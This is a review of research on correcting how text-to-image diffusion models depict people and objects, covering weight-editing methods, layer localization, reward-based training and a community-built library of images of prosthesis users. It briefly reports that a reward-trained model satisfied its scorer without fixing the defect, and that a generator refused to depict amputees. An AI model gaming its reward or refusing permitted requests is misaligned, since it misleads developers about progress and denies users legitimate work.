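Most of the work that builds on these formulas is about erasing styles, objects or famous faces. The same mathematics applies to corrections, but correction is harder than erasure because it has to replace the wrong depiction with the right one, not just remove it.

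Recent methods keep much of the original design. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from the usual three lists: concepts to erase, a substitute for each, and concepts to keep. *FADE* (2026), which removes concepts from a video generator, still edits the key and value projections, on the grounds that text can influence the video in that model only through them. *Empty SPACE* (2026) substitutes one concept for another as UCE does, but computes the new matrix over several rounds and makes it sparse, with many entries equal to zero.

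Later researchers have replaced UCE's compromise between editing and preserving more often than any other part of the method. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that listing a concept for preservation doesn't guarantee that it stays unchanged. If the concept's embedding overlaps with the edited one, by a measure that takes the whole list into account, the concept has to move by at least a corresponding fraction of the edit. In the last column of the rose table, for example, the listed poppies still move more than a third as far as the roses.

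Their alternative allows only changes that have no effect on the listed embeddings. If $\Delta W$ is the change to the matrix, then $\Delta W c_j$ must be zero for every protected $c_j$. The changes that meet this condition form a null space. With only "poppies" protected, this method gives the same matrix as UCE. If "teapot" is protected too, no nonzero change meets the condition, so the roses stay red. The length of the list therefore matters more under a strict guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues recommend a short list of closely related concepts.

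Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods by erasing ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A classifier's accuracy on images of the other nine fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points with UCE and 2.4 with the new method. In theory, the new method should cause no drop. They explain that a word's embedding also depends on its position in the prompt and on the words around it, so the vector in an actual prompt never exactly matches the one on the list. This limits any method that protects words by listing them.

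The difference grows with the number of edits. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) erased 100 celebrities from a model and then tested whether it could still draw 100 others. A face recognizer identified 90% of the images of those others before the edit, 21% after UCE and 86% after their null-space method. To leave enough room for the edit, they drop concepts that it would hardly affect from the preservation set. In *ACE*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) also use a null space, but add a step to stop traces of the erased concept from returning when the keys and values combine in the attention layer.

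Other researchers kept the idea of a source and a destination but changed different weights. In *ReFACT* (2023), Arad, Orgad and Belinkov edited the text encoder, partly because TIME has no natural way to express a change such as "apple" to "avocado", where the destination isn't a more specific version of the source. He et al. changed only the 768 numbers that represent the edited word when it enters the encoder. Efficacy on TIME's own test was 93.2%, and prompts without that word gave exactly the same images as before. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), Kumar, Joly et al. abandoned closed-form edits because repeated edits accumulate and distort the model. They replaced one layer between the text encoder and the image network with a trained substitute in which individual concepts can be switched off.

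UCE is also still a standard baseline for correcting gender imbalance. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports better balance than UCE on three of four professions and a near tie on the fourth. However, it takes UCE's figures from the 2023 paper instead of rerunning the method, so differences in the test images could account for some of the gap.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) applies the closed-form idea to a broader class of models that connect text and images. It tests both open prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", and prompts that explicitly ask for the gender the original model favored. The second kind checks for overcorrection, which is common among debiasing methods and which the average imbalance misses. An overcorrected model gives a balanced mixture for the open prompt but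 often struggles to draw a male doctor when the user asks for one, so the edit has replaced a misrepresentation in the default output with one that is hard to fix by prompting.

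## Which weights should be changed, and do the methods carry over to newer models?

TIME and UCE change the matrices that carry text into the image network. An editor can also change the text encoder, or the vector that represents a word before the encoder processes it. These changes can be far smaller and depend less on the design of the image network, which matters because many newer generators lack the cross-attention layers that TIME and UCE edit.

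### Replacing the Prince of Wales

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in August 2022, a few weeks before Prince Charles became king, so it draws Charles when prompted for "The Prince of Wales". *ReFACT* uses this as a test case, and its method makes the same prompt produce Prince William by changing about 0.24% of the model's weights, all in one matrix of the text encoder.

The encoder has 12 blocks. In each block, a self-attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. ReFACT edits $W$, the second matrix of one MLP, and treats it as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each key $k$. These keys and values are separate from the ones in cross-attention.

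The editing program first computes the title's key, $k^*$, by running several prompts containing "The Prince of Wales" through the encoder and averaging the vectors at the title's last token, "Wales".

The new value $v^*$ takes longer to find. The program tries different outputs $v$ for the MLP at "Wales" and checks how each one affects the vector at the end-of-text marker, which summarizes the whole prompt. It searches for the $v$ that minimizes

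$$\frac{\exp\bigl(d(E_v(s),E(x_1))\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\bigl(d(E_v(s),E(x_j))\bigr)}$$

Here $E_v(s)$ is the summary of "The Prince of Wales" with $v$ in place, $E(x_1)$ is the unedited encoder's summary of "Prince William", and $d$ is the distance between two summaries. The other texts $x_j$ include "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions such as "A cat". The fraction is small when the edited summary of "The Prince of Wales" is close to the summary of "Prince William" and far from those of the other texts.

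A formula then inserts the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. Any other key $x$ receives a share of the change equal to $(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot x$ divided by $(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k^*$. In TIME, the plain overlap between two embeddings determines this share. Here the matrix $C$, estimated from the keys of Wikipedia text, reduces the change along directions that are common in ordinary text.

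The formula protects common words partly by letting rare ones change more. For example, let $k^*=(1,1)$ and suppose ordinary text mostly uses the first direction, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A common word with the key $(1,0)$ then moves 10% as far as the edited title, compared with 50% if $C$ were the identity. A rare word with the key $(0,1)$ moves 90% as far, up from 50%.

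On TIME's test set, ReFACT had an efficacy of 98%, a generality of 88% and a specificity of 79%, compared with 83%, 64% and 76% for TIME. On RoAD, a new set of 100 edits to roles and appearances, ReFACT scored 93%, 87% and 95%. TIME did much worse on RoAD, where most of the source and destination prompts share no words for it to match. After 90 successive edits to one model, ReFACT still worked almost as well as for single edits.

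ReFACT's main weakness is that it sometimes changed a person's identity when the researchers tried to change one facial feature, while TIME preserved the face better. This would be a serious flaw when correcting how a model depicts a real person.

The leading example in *ReFACT* replaces Donald Trump with Joe Biden as president of the United States. That correction went out of date when Trump returned to office in January 2025, so someone has to keep checking edits like this one.

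### Changing the vector for one word

Before the encoder processes a prompt, it looks up each token in a table that holds one fixed vector per token. He, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Minimal, Local, and Robust*, call their method of changing only the edited word's vector EmbEdit. To make "bear" mean a polar bear, it adjusts that vector to minimize

$$L=\frac{1}{td}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl(h_{\text{orig}}^{(j,i)}-h_{\text{new}}^{(j,i)}\bigr)^2$$

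where $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the encoder's final output for the original phrase, $h_{\text{new}}$ is its output for the explicit one, $t$ is the number of tokens compared and $d$ is the number of entries per token. The program stops when the loss has fallen to 20% or 30% of its starting value. For a word with a single token, it changes 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2,048 in SDXL and 4,864 in FLUX. Restoring the old vector undoes the edit completely.

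The table shows the percentages that He and colleagues measured on TIME's test set and, for successive edits, on a mixture that may also include RoAD.

| Model and type of edit | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, single | TIME | 87 | 70 | 66 |
| SD 1.4, single | EmbEdit | 93 | 83 | 77 |
| SDXL, single | TIME | 81 | 51 | 79 |
| SDXL, single | EmbEdit | 93 | 78 | 88 |
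| SD 1.4, successive | ReFACT | 76 | 71 | 75 |
| SD 1.4, successive | EmbEdit | 97 | 86 | 70 |
| SDXL, successive | ReFACT | 51 | 36 | 91 |
| SDXL, successive | EmbEdit | 91 | 89 | 77 |
| FLUX, single | EmbEdit | 98 | 68 | 73 |

EmbEdit beats TIME on every measure, but its advantage over ReFACT is less clear. ReFACT has higher specificity in the two successive tests, partly because edits that fail also do less damage. On RoAD alone, ReFACT is about one point ahead on efficacy and generality, although the paper's text says EmbEdit wins on all three measures. EmbEdit is eight points ahead on specificity there and takes 0.37 seconds per edit, compared with about 90 for ReFACT.

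Successive edits with TIME made both Stable Diffusion models produce only noise. Orgad and colleagues had combined 82 edits in one model without this problem, so the method of combining edits evidently matters.

Because EmbEdit changes only one word's vector, an edit to "doctor" cannot affect "physician". The edit also affects unrelated phrases that contain the word. After an edit that made ice cream strawberry-flavored, "a bucket of ice" came out red. Another edit, from "mushroom" to "purple mushroom", produced objects that barely looked like mushrooms. He and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of purple mushrooms.

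For professions, EmbEdit minimizes the sum of the squared distances to the encoder's outputs for attributes such as "female" and "male". That sum is smallest at the average of those outputs. With two attributes, the average is equally far from both, but with three or more it usually isn't equally far from all of them, so the method doesn't guarantee balance among several ethnic groups. Even with two attributes, equal distance doesn't ensure equal numbers of pictures.

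In a test on six professions, the imbalance score was 0.12 after EmbEdit, 0.31 after TIME and 0.39 after UCE. The comparison with UCE is doubtful because five of UCE's six percentages cannot come from the 144 images per profession that the paper describes. They fit samples of 26 to 29 images. The starting score is also unclear, since the paper reports 0.60 but the score calculated from its percentages is 0.72.

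### Looking for where knowledge is stored

Causal tracing is a way to find the parts of a network that matter for a particular piece of knowledge. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to early Stable Diffusion:

1. Generate a picture from a prompt such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and save the output of every layer.
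2. Add random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh" and generate again. The style disappears.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one layer's output with the saved one.
4. Check whether the style returns, and repeat the test for each layer.

In the image network, many layers could restore the picture, and which ones did depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object. The cross-attention layers mostly had little effect. In the text encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token restored the picture.

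The researchers then edited a matrix in that layer with a formula like TIME's, a method they call DiffQuickFix. With the president edit, the images' similarity to a caption naming Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and similarity to one naming Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit didn't work in the 11 later self-attention layers.

Edits to other layers can also work. ReFACT worked best in the MLPs of layers 7 and 9 of the same kind of encoder, and TIME and UCE succeed in the cross-attention layers that causal tracing found unimportant. Tracing finds states that can restore the correct image when the prompt is corrupted, but an edit can also work by changing the information as it passes through another layer.

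The single state found in the encoder also doesn't appear in all later models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in SDXL, which has two text encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. The paper therefore tried a more direct test, LocoGen, which gives a few neighboring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. Two layers controlled style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three of 70 did in SDXL. Human evaluators confirmed the expected change in 93% of 132 image pairs.

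LocoEdit, which edits only the layers found this way, worked on models up to SDXL but not on DeepFloyd. DeepFloyd uses T5 as its text encoder instead of CLIP. In CLIP, tokens can draw only on the words before them, so the last token of a subject holds most of the encoder's information about that subject. In T5, tokens also draw on the words after them, so information about the subject reaches other tokens too, and an edit to the subject's last token misses it.

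These tests all put the attribute in the prompt, but a default arises when the prompt leaves it out. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated pictures from open prompts such as "a photo of a person" and labeled them with a classifier. They then tested how well a simple statistical model could predict each label from the activity of a single layer. Predictions were better from self-attention layers than from cross-attention layers.

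A layer that predicts the outcome well doesn't necessarily determine it, so Zaleska and colleagues also tested steering, which changes a layer's activity during generation but leaves the weights unchanged. They steered two to four such layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward the less common outcome. If their target was an even split, this moved the gender ratio from about 90:10 to about 56:44. Fine-tuning the weights of selected layers moved it only to about 88:12. The layers that work best for steering may therefore be poor targets for a permanent correction.

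### When text and image share attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine text and image tokens in one operation, called joint attention. *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) gives the formula as

$$A_{\text{joint}}=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{[Q_t\oplus Q_i]\,[K_t\oplus K_i]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_t\oplus V_i]$$

where $t$ marks text, $i$ marks the image, $\oplus$ joins the two lists of tokens and $d$ is the length of a key. In cross-attention, only the image draws on the text. Here the text draws on the image as well, so the vector for "CEO" changes from layer to layer.

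This undermines the formulas behind TIME and UCE, which need a fixed source embedding $c_i$ for each matrix. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same embedding from the encoder. With joint attention, the input to the later layers also depends on the partly denoised image, and therefore on the seed and the step. An editor would have to choose a way to average over many images. *EraseAnything++* (2026) cites FLUX's lack of cross-attention layers and its T5 encoder as the main obstacles to adapting erasure methods such as UCE. But it finds that text embeddings and attention maps are still linearly related, so adapting these methods may still be possible.

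Another difficulty is that some layers use the same weights for text and images. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes FLUX.1's "double-stream" blocks, in which text and image have separate weights and interact only through attention. The model's "single-stream" blocks share weights between the two, so changing how they process a word also changes how they process the picture. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing version, has 19 double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks (*Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026), while FLUX.2-dev has 8 double-stream and 48 single-stream blocks (*Chimera*, 2026). The share of blocks with separate text weights fell from a third to a seventh between the two models.

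The important layers can still be found. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine which words appear on a sign in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*. LocoGen's method of giving one layer a new prompt embedding doesn't suit joint attention, so they saved the text keys and values from a run with the desired words and inserted them into a run with the original words. Three of 70 attention layers controlled the words in SDXL, one of 22 in DeepFloyd and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers held less than 1% of each model's weights. However, written words are an unusually specific target, and the depiction of a surgeon may depend on more layers.

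In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of subjects on three models, FLUX, SANA and PixArt-α. They measured how much each text token contributed to the image in each block, then replaced the prompt in the highest-scoring blocks with a more general one. In FLUX, this removed famous people, landmarks and copyrighted characters more effectively than it removed animals, which apparently depend on more of the network.

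The experiment changed weights only in PixArt-α, which, unlike FLUX, still has cross-attention. Fine-tuning five of its 28 blocks erased artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and used roughly 30% less memory. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would work in FLUX.

*FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced stereotypes in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 to specific layers by copying one layer's output at a time from a run with a different prompt. A small number of layers had most of the effect. Early ones shaped the image's structure, middle ones drew the stereotyped concept from the text, and late ones spread it across the image. The method steers these layers during generation without changing the weights, partly because changing them would require a separate copy of the model for each fairness target. But as with prompt revision, anyone who runs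 the model without the extra code gets the old defaults.

### Editing a language model that makes pictures

Some newer generators rely on a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images. Qwen-Image-Edit uses one called Qwen2.5-VL to interpret its input. BAGEL, an open model described in *G²TR* (2026), combines image understanding and generation more closely. It has a separate component for each, but the two share self-attention over a single sequence of tokens.

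In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching such a model a fact in words also corrects its pictures. They made 2,971 edits on three open models, many of them deliberately false, such as "an apple is blue". For each edit, they changed the language model's weights with MEMIT or one of two similar methods, then requested a picture without mentioning the new fact.

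The best result for pictures was 18.5%, from BLIP3o-4B, which gave the new answer in text 76% of the time. For facts about relations, such as a person's occupation, another model reached 92% in text but only 13% in pictures. True corrections may transfer better than edits such as making apples blue, because they don't always have to override such strong associations.

Gao and colleagues traced much of the loss to the connection between the language model and the image generator. A small change inside the language model can alter its next word but have little effect on the signal that guides the image. In Ovis-U1, this signal also passes through a fixed layer that compresses it and can weaken the edit further.

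When the edited model described the relevant facts in words before generating the image, the success rate rose from 10% to 28% in Ovis-U1, but only from 18.5% to 19.3% in BLIP3o-4B. This resembles prompt revision, since the edited model adds the correction to its own prompt.

### Which methods work on which models?

| Method | What it changes | Where it has worked | Known difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
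| TIME | Key and value projections | SD 1.4, SDXL | Needs cross-attention |
| UCE | Key and value projections | Early Stable Diffusion | Needs cross-attention |
| DiffQuickFix | First self-attention layer of the text encoder | Early Stable Diffusion | No single causal state in SDXL's encoders |
| LocoEdit | Key and value projections in a few layers | SD 1.5, SD 2.1, SDXL | Failed on DeepFloyd |
| ReFACT | One MLP matrix in the text encoder | SD 1.4 | Weak after many edits to SDXL |
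| EmbEdit | The input vector of a word | SD 1.4, SDXL, FLUX | Misses synonyms |
| Fine-tuning selected blocks | 5 to 9 of 28 blocks | PixArt-α | Untested on joint attention |
| MEMIT and similar methods | Middle layers of a language model | Mostly text answers | Pictures seldom change |

EmbEdit is the only method in the table with measured corrections on a model that uses joint attention, and nobody has compared it with another weight edit on such a model. FLUX.1 dates from 2024, and none of these studies edits the weights of FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image, so the evidence for current open-weight models is indirect. EmbEdit should be the easiest to transfer, because any generator with a text encoder has a table of word vectors. But if the encoder is a large language model, the altered vector passes through many more layers, which makes the result hard to predict.

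Anyone can edit an open model or fine-tune it afterward, and fine-tuning weakened gender corrections in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025). Outsiders can't edit a closed model because the company keeps the weights private. They can't steer it either, since methods such as FairFlow need access to hidden layers or attention, as *Strike a POSE* (2026) points out. They can only change their inputs, such as the prompt or a reference picture, and report the outputs.

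## How can a model be corrected when it cannot draw the right picture at all?

TIME makes an open prompt behave like an explicit one, so it can do little when the explicit prompt fails too. Orgad and colleagues did not design it to teach a model new visual concepts. They found a correlation of 0.73 between the unedited model's success with explicit prompts and the success of the edits, so the model's existing ability statistically accounts for about half of the variation in how well the edits worked (0.73 squared is 0.53).

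Such an edit can even do harm when the misrepresentation resists prompting. Suppose "an office worker with a prosthetic arm" nearly always produces a cyborg. If an editor copied the effect of that prompt onto "an office worker", the model would draw cyborgs when asked for any office worker.

### When the explicit prompt works sometimes

Many explicit prompts work some of the time, and an edit can still help in those cases. Suppose the open prompt gives the right picture 2% of the time and the explicit prompt 40%. An edit that perfectly copied the explicit prompt's behavior to the open prompt would raise the open prompt's success rate to about 40%. That is a large gain for people who use the open prompt, but the explicit prompt would still give a wrong picture 60% of the time.

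To get past a 40% success rate, a developer could look for a more reliable wording and use that as the destination. Another option is to generate 500 images from the explicit prompt, have people discard the wrong ones, and train the model on the 200 or so that remain. This becomes impractical as the success rate falls, since at 1% someone would have to generate and check about 20,000 images to collect 200 good ones. If the model never draws the right picture, the training images have to come from outside it.

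### Using pictures as the target

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents EMCID, a method that can take its target from either a prompt or a set of pictures. Like ReFACT, EMCID edits MLP matrices in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it spreads the change over 11 of the encoder's 12 layers.

The first stage handles each concept separately. It looks for an offset $\delta$, a list of numbers to add to an MLP's output at the last token of the concept's name. When the target is a set of pictures, the program adds a known amount of noise to one of them and has the image network estimate that noise, guided by the prompt with the offset in place. The better the prompt describes the picture, the better the estimate tends to be. The program therefore adjusts $\delta$ to minimize the average error

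$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t,t}\,\lVert \epsilon(x_t,E_{\delta}(p),t)-\epsilon_t\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\epsilon_t$ is the noise that the program added, $E_\delta(p)$ is the encoder's output for prompt $p$ with the offset, and $\epsilon(\cdot)$ is the network's estimate. This is the usual training loss for a diffusion model, except that only the offset changes. When a working destination prompt exists, the program compares the estimate with the one that prompt produces, and also pulls the encoder's summaries of the two prompts together.

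The second stage writes all the offsets into the weights with a closed-form edit. For each matrix, it minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old}}\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new}}\lVert Wk_i-v_i^*\rVert^2$$

The first sum preserves the matrix's existing behavior, using keys from a large set of image captions. The second installs the new values $v_i^*$, which include the offsets. Raising $\alpha$ from its default of 0.5 strengthens the edits but preserves other concepts less well.

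Xiong and colleagues tested EMCID on their own benchmark, ICEB, which is based on the 1,000 classes of the photo collection ImageNet. One part tests replacing up to 300 classes with similar ones. The other, which is closer to correcting a misrepresentation, contains 140 names that Stable Diffusion misinterprets. For example, it fails when prompted with "snowbird" but can draw the same bird when prompted with "junco". The edit makes "snowbird" work like "junco" in a prompt.

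An image classifier scored each picture from 0 to 1 by its confidence that the picture showed the right thing. The table gives the change in that confidence after all 140 corrections, along with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better.

| | UCE | EMCID |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected names, simple prompts | −0.03 | +0.57 |
| Corrected names, varied prompts | −0.08 | +0.35 |
| Concepts that should not change | −0.75 | −0.14 |
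| FID (13.9 before editing) | 138.4 | 15.0 |

UCE badly damaged the model here, so outperforming it shows little. The gains of 0.57 and 0.35 are substantial in themselves, but the loss of 0.14 on unrelated concepts is also considerable. The first stage takes up to 92 seconds per concept on a high-end consumer graphics card, so 140 names would take up to about three and a half hours on one card, or less if split across several. The second stage takes under 10 seconds even for 300 concepts.

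In all these cases the model could already draw the subject under another name. Xiong and colleagues also tried six classes that Stable Diffusion could not draw properly, using only reference photos as the target. They show example pictures in which the correction worked but report no scores. These six classes are the only direct evidence that EMCID can help when no prompt works.

EMCID is also limited because it never changes the image network and can only find a better signal to send to it. The search may reach signals that no ordinary sentence produces, which could explain the six successes. But if the network has never learned how a prosthetic hand joins a forearm, no signal will make it draw one correctly.

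### Training on a small set of pictures

To teach the image network a new shape, a developer has to change its weights, usually by fine-tuning it on pictures of the subject. Collecting a few hundred pictures is feasible, but a model trained on so few may reproduce the individual photos, including their backgrounds and poses.

In 2024, Zhixuan Liu and colleagues published SCoFT (Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning), an early method for this problem. They worked with communities to collect a small set of pictures representing the communities' cultures. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to move its images toward those pictures and away from its own earlier stereotyped output. The method compares high-level features instead of exact pixels, to discourage the model from memorizing the pictures.

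In a study with 51 participants from five countries, ordinary fine-tuning on the collected pictures made the images more culturally relevant and less stereotyped than the original model's. SCoFT improved them further, so part of the benefit came from the data and part from the training method. This approach mainly requires human work, because people who know the subject have to find and describe the pictures.

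### Rewarding better pictures

Reward-based training needs no example pictures. The model generates images, a separate program scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. The quality of the correction depends on what the scoring program can recognize.

Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, use a score together with a map of the areas that are wrong. In each round, the original model and the one in training draw the same prompt from the same noise. If $\hat I_0$ is the original picture and $\hat I$ the new one, training maximizes

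$$r(\hat I,c)-\beta\,\lVert(1-M)\odot(\hat I_0-\hat I)\rVert$$

Here $r$ is the score for prompt $c$, and $M$ is a mask that equals 1 in the faulty areas and 0 elsewhere. Because $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, the second term penalizes changes only outside the faulty areas, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta=0$ the method becomes DRaFT, an earlier kind of reward training that can redraw the whole picture.

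To save memory and computation, Focus-N-Fix uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original matrix fixed and learns a correction $AB$, the product of two thin matrices. At the rank of 64 used here, correcting a 768 by 768 matrix means training 98,304 numbers instead of 589,824. Focus-N-Fix also traces the score back through only the last two of the 50 generation steps.

The researchers used 50,000 neutral prompts to train one version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce less sexualized pictures. They trained another version to produce fewer visual defects, such as distorted fingers. For each goal, they used 100 prompts on which the original model had failed, and eleven people per prompt compared the new version's pictures with the original's.

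| Goal | Method | Improved | Got worse | Got worse in another respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sexualized | DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Less sexualized | Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Fewer defects | DRaFT | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Fewer defects | Focus-N-Fix | 56% | 7% | 7% |

The mask mostly prevented unintended damage. DRaFT sometimes satisfied the scoring program without fixing the problem, for example by removing the garbled writing from a coffee mug.

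Neither goal involved a subject that the model couldn't draw. A prompt like "A statue of a mermaid" produced unrequested nude torsos, which is a bad default. Xing and colleagues also warn that missing objects are hard to locate on a map of faulty areas, so the method might remove an extra arm more easily than add a missing prosthesis.

*APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of training prompts. Language models write 2,609 test prompts, each with up to ten yes-or-no criteria, such as "exactly two puppies are present". In each round, the image model generates images for 120 of these prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini checks them against the criteria. GPT-5.4 reads the results and writes 480 new training prompts, mostly targeting the model's weaknesses. After 20 training steps, the cycle repeats.

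The reward for a picture is the share of the criteria it meets. If the criteria were a Black doctor, a white child and the doctor treating the child, a picture of a Black doctor treating a Black child would score two thirds. Partial credit lets the model learn from pictures that are only partly right. But when all the pictures for a prompt get the same score, this kind of training has no better picture to learn from. Focus-N-Fix can learn even from a single bad picture, because its scoring program also calculates how changing the pixels would raise the score.

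Zhang and colleagues used APT on four diffusion models. Each model's average score over five benchmarks rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100, two to six points more than with training prompts chosen by experts. None of these benchmarks is about misrepresented groups, but one includes a difficult kind of explicit request, placing objects correctly, as in "a photo of a bird below a skateboard".

| Model | Correct placement before APT | After APT |
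|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| LongCat-Image | 52.8% | 78.0% |
| Lens | 54.8% | 83.5% |

The two models that started weakest improved the least. This is consistent with training needing some successes to reinforce, but four models are too few to establish this, and FLUX.1-dev was trained for only half as many steps as the others.

APT can also help when a model starts with a low score. In another run, APT used the placement benchmark's own test set to find weaknesses, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 26% to 68%. However, the model's success at giving two objects the right colors fell from 56% to 36%, and it got worse at following long prompts. Because the model started well above zero, the experiment doesn't show what APT can do for a picture that the model never gets right.

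APT requires no photos or human raters, but it takes a lot of computation. A full run of 400 steps uses 9,600 training prompts, and each picture needs up to ten judgments. Training also made the pictures for a given prompt more alike, lowering a diversity score by 17% to 35%, depending on the model. If the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, accepted a science-fiction arm as a realistic prosthesis, APT would train the model to draw more arms like it. Accurate information about how the subject looks still has to come from either pictures or the judge.

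### Dear AI

People with limb loss have set out to supply those pictures themselves. One of them is Andreas Onea, an Austrian television presenter and Paralympic swimmer who lost his left arm in a car crash as a child. When AI pictures of people as toy action figures became popular, Onea tried to make one of himself. According to *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly* (Zerfass, 2026), an article published by Microsoft, the results showed half an arm, two arms or a shapeless stump. Sometimes the system refused, on the grounds that depicting an amputation would violate its guidelines.

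Zerfass doesn't name the generator or give a success rate, so this is an anecdote, but other evidence supports it. Disability Scoop's *Microsoft Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025) reports that earlier versions of Microsoft's generator could not produce a picture of limb difference. The company then worked with disabled people to train its models on more authentic pictures. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, a study of pictures of disability, 21 participants wrote and revised their own prompts, but this largely failed to improve the depictions. The problem varies between models, however, as Peinl found with the ballet dancer's prosthetic leg.

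Onea's refusals probably have a different cause from the misshapen arms. If a content filter blocks the request, better training pictures won't help, and the company has to change the filter.

Onea helped lead a project to build a library of better pictures, backed by the German prosthetics manufacturer Ottobock and by Microsoft. In its announcement, Ottobock (2026) says that 444 AI-generated images across 37 occupations showed no one with a visible disability. It also says that nearly 100% of AI depictions of disability default to a manual wheelchair, and that people with limb loss appear with exaggerated "bionic or cyborg aesthetics".

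The first figure comes from Sadeghiani's *Generative AI Carries Non-Democratic Biases and Stereotypes* (2025), as Ottobock's *Human reality, not cyborg clichés* (2026) acknowledges. Sadeghiani generated the images with Microsoft Designer, Meta AI and Ideogram, which works out to four per occupation from each. If the images were independent, finding no disabled people in 444 of them would put the true share below about 0.7%. That is far below the World Health Organization's estimate, cited by Zerfass, that 16% of people have a significant disability, although many disabilities are invisible. But Sadeghiani was studying who appears in pictures of different occupations, so the study shows that the three generators left disabled people out by default, not that they were unable to draw them.

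The wheelchair figure is too sweeping, although it matches what Abdel Magid and colleagues found for one prompt, "a person with a disability", in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Ottobock gives no count for the cyborgs. Of its three claims, the cyborg claim bears most directly on whether models can draw a realistic prosthesis, so a count would be particularly useful.

The prosthesis users began by deciding what good representation meant to them. According to Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing*, they chose reference images and identified the themes that were hardest for AI to depict correctly, such as work, family and daily independence. More than 60 people from around the world submitted pictures and videos, and Ottobock added material from its archives. Community members selected from this material and annotated their selection with what each image shows and why it matters. They also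 compared AI-generated images with their themes. One of the annotated images shows a father with two prosthetic legs preparing dinner for his child.

They did this in Microsoft's Community Library Creator. Thieme, Marques and colleagues developed the tool over three months with three disability organizations (*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, 2026). *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes three other libraries of 400 images each, made by people who are blind or have low vision and by people with dwarfism. Each organization involved committed to three to four months of work and received financial support.

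Ottobock released its library on July 22, 2026, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The library has two datasets, one for upper limbs and one for lower limbs, with around 800 images in total. Zerfass says each dataset also has up to 100 videos. Anyone can download the datasets for free after registering and agreeing to use them responsibly.

It is unclear whether 800 images are enough. Anja Thieme, the Microsoft researcher who oversees the project, told Zerfass that models can be trained with considerably less data if its quality is high, but gave no figures. The upper-limb set covers people who have lost a hand, a forearm or a whole arm. If it were split equally among these groups, each would have only about 130 images, spread over many activities and types of prosthesis.

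The library was released without an evaluation of any model trained on it. Ottobock's announcements and Zerfass's article name no such model and give no before-and-after results. Zerfass writes that the images "will then be used to train AI models", and Ottobock's introduction on Hugging Face describes two datasets but no model. The community members judged AI-generated images to help build the library, not to test its effect. Ottobock's statement that AI systems "will now have accurate representation" is therefore premature. The library makes better training possible, but developers still have to train models on it.

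A first test would be fairly cheap. A developer could fine-tune an open model on most of the library and give the old and new versions the same plain prompts, such as "a woman with a prosthetic forearm typing at a desk". Prosthesis users would judge the pictures without knowing which version made them. Some prompts should ask for a person with one arm and no prosthesis, because a model trained mainly on prosthesis users might add one to everyone with a missing limb. Onea, for example, used to present on television without a prosthesis. If the old model got 8 pictures out of 40 right and the new one got 20, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred tries.

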